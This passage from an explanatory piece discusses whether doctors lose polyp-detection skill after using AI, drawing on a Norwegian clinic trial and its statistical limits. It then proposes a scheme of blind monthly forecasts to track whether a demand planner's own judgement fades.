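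Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss at three Norwegian clinics, where 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but only two of the seven improved, and those two performed more than half of the examinations in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between doctors and patients left almost no change.

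The trial can't rule out a substantial loss of skill. By the standard formula, detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent takes about 1,375 examinations in each phase. The researchers planned 688 per phase for each experience group, which is enough only when the two groups are combined. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. A phase of about 100 examinations may also be too short for skill to fade.

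Both studies are about spotting things on a screen, so they are weak evidence about how fast a planner's knowledge of her customers would fade. Sánchez's advice to measure people's performance both with and without the AI still applies to her. Each month, the company can pick 20 products at random and ask her to forecast them before she sees the model's numbers. At five minutes each, this takes 100 minutes and costs $100. The company also needs these independent forecasts to update the weight it gives her judgement.

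One month's forecasts for twenty products are too few to judge her by. Over a year, the company can compare her error on 240 forecasts with that of an unchanged version of the model on the same products, which allows for months when demand was unusually hard to predict. If her error grows relative to the model's, she may need more practice or better contact with customers. The practice may not preserve her skill, but the company would have a chance to notice the decline before the next lockdown or product launch, when it would most need her judgement.
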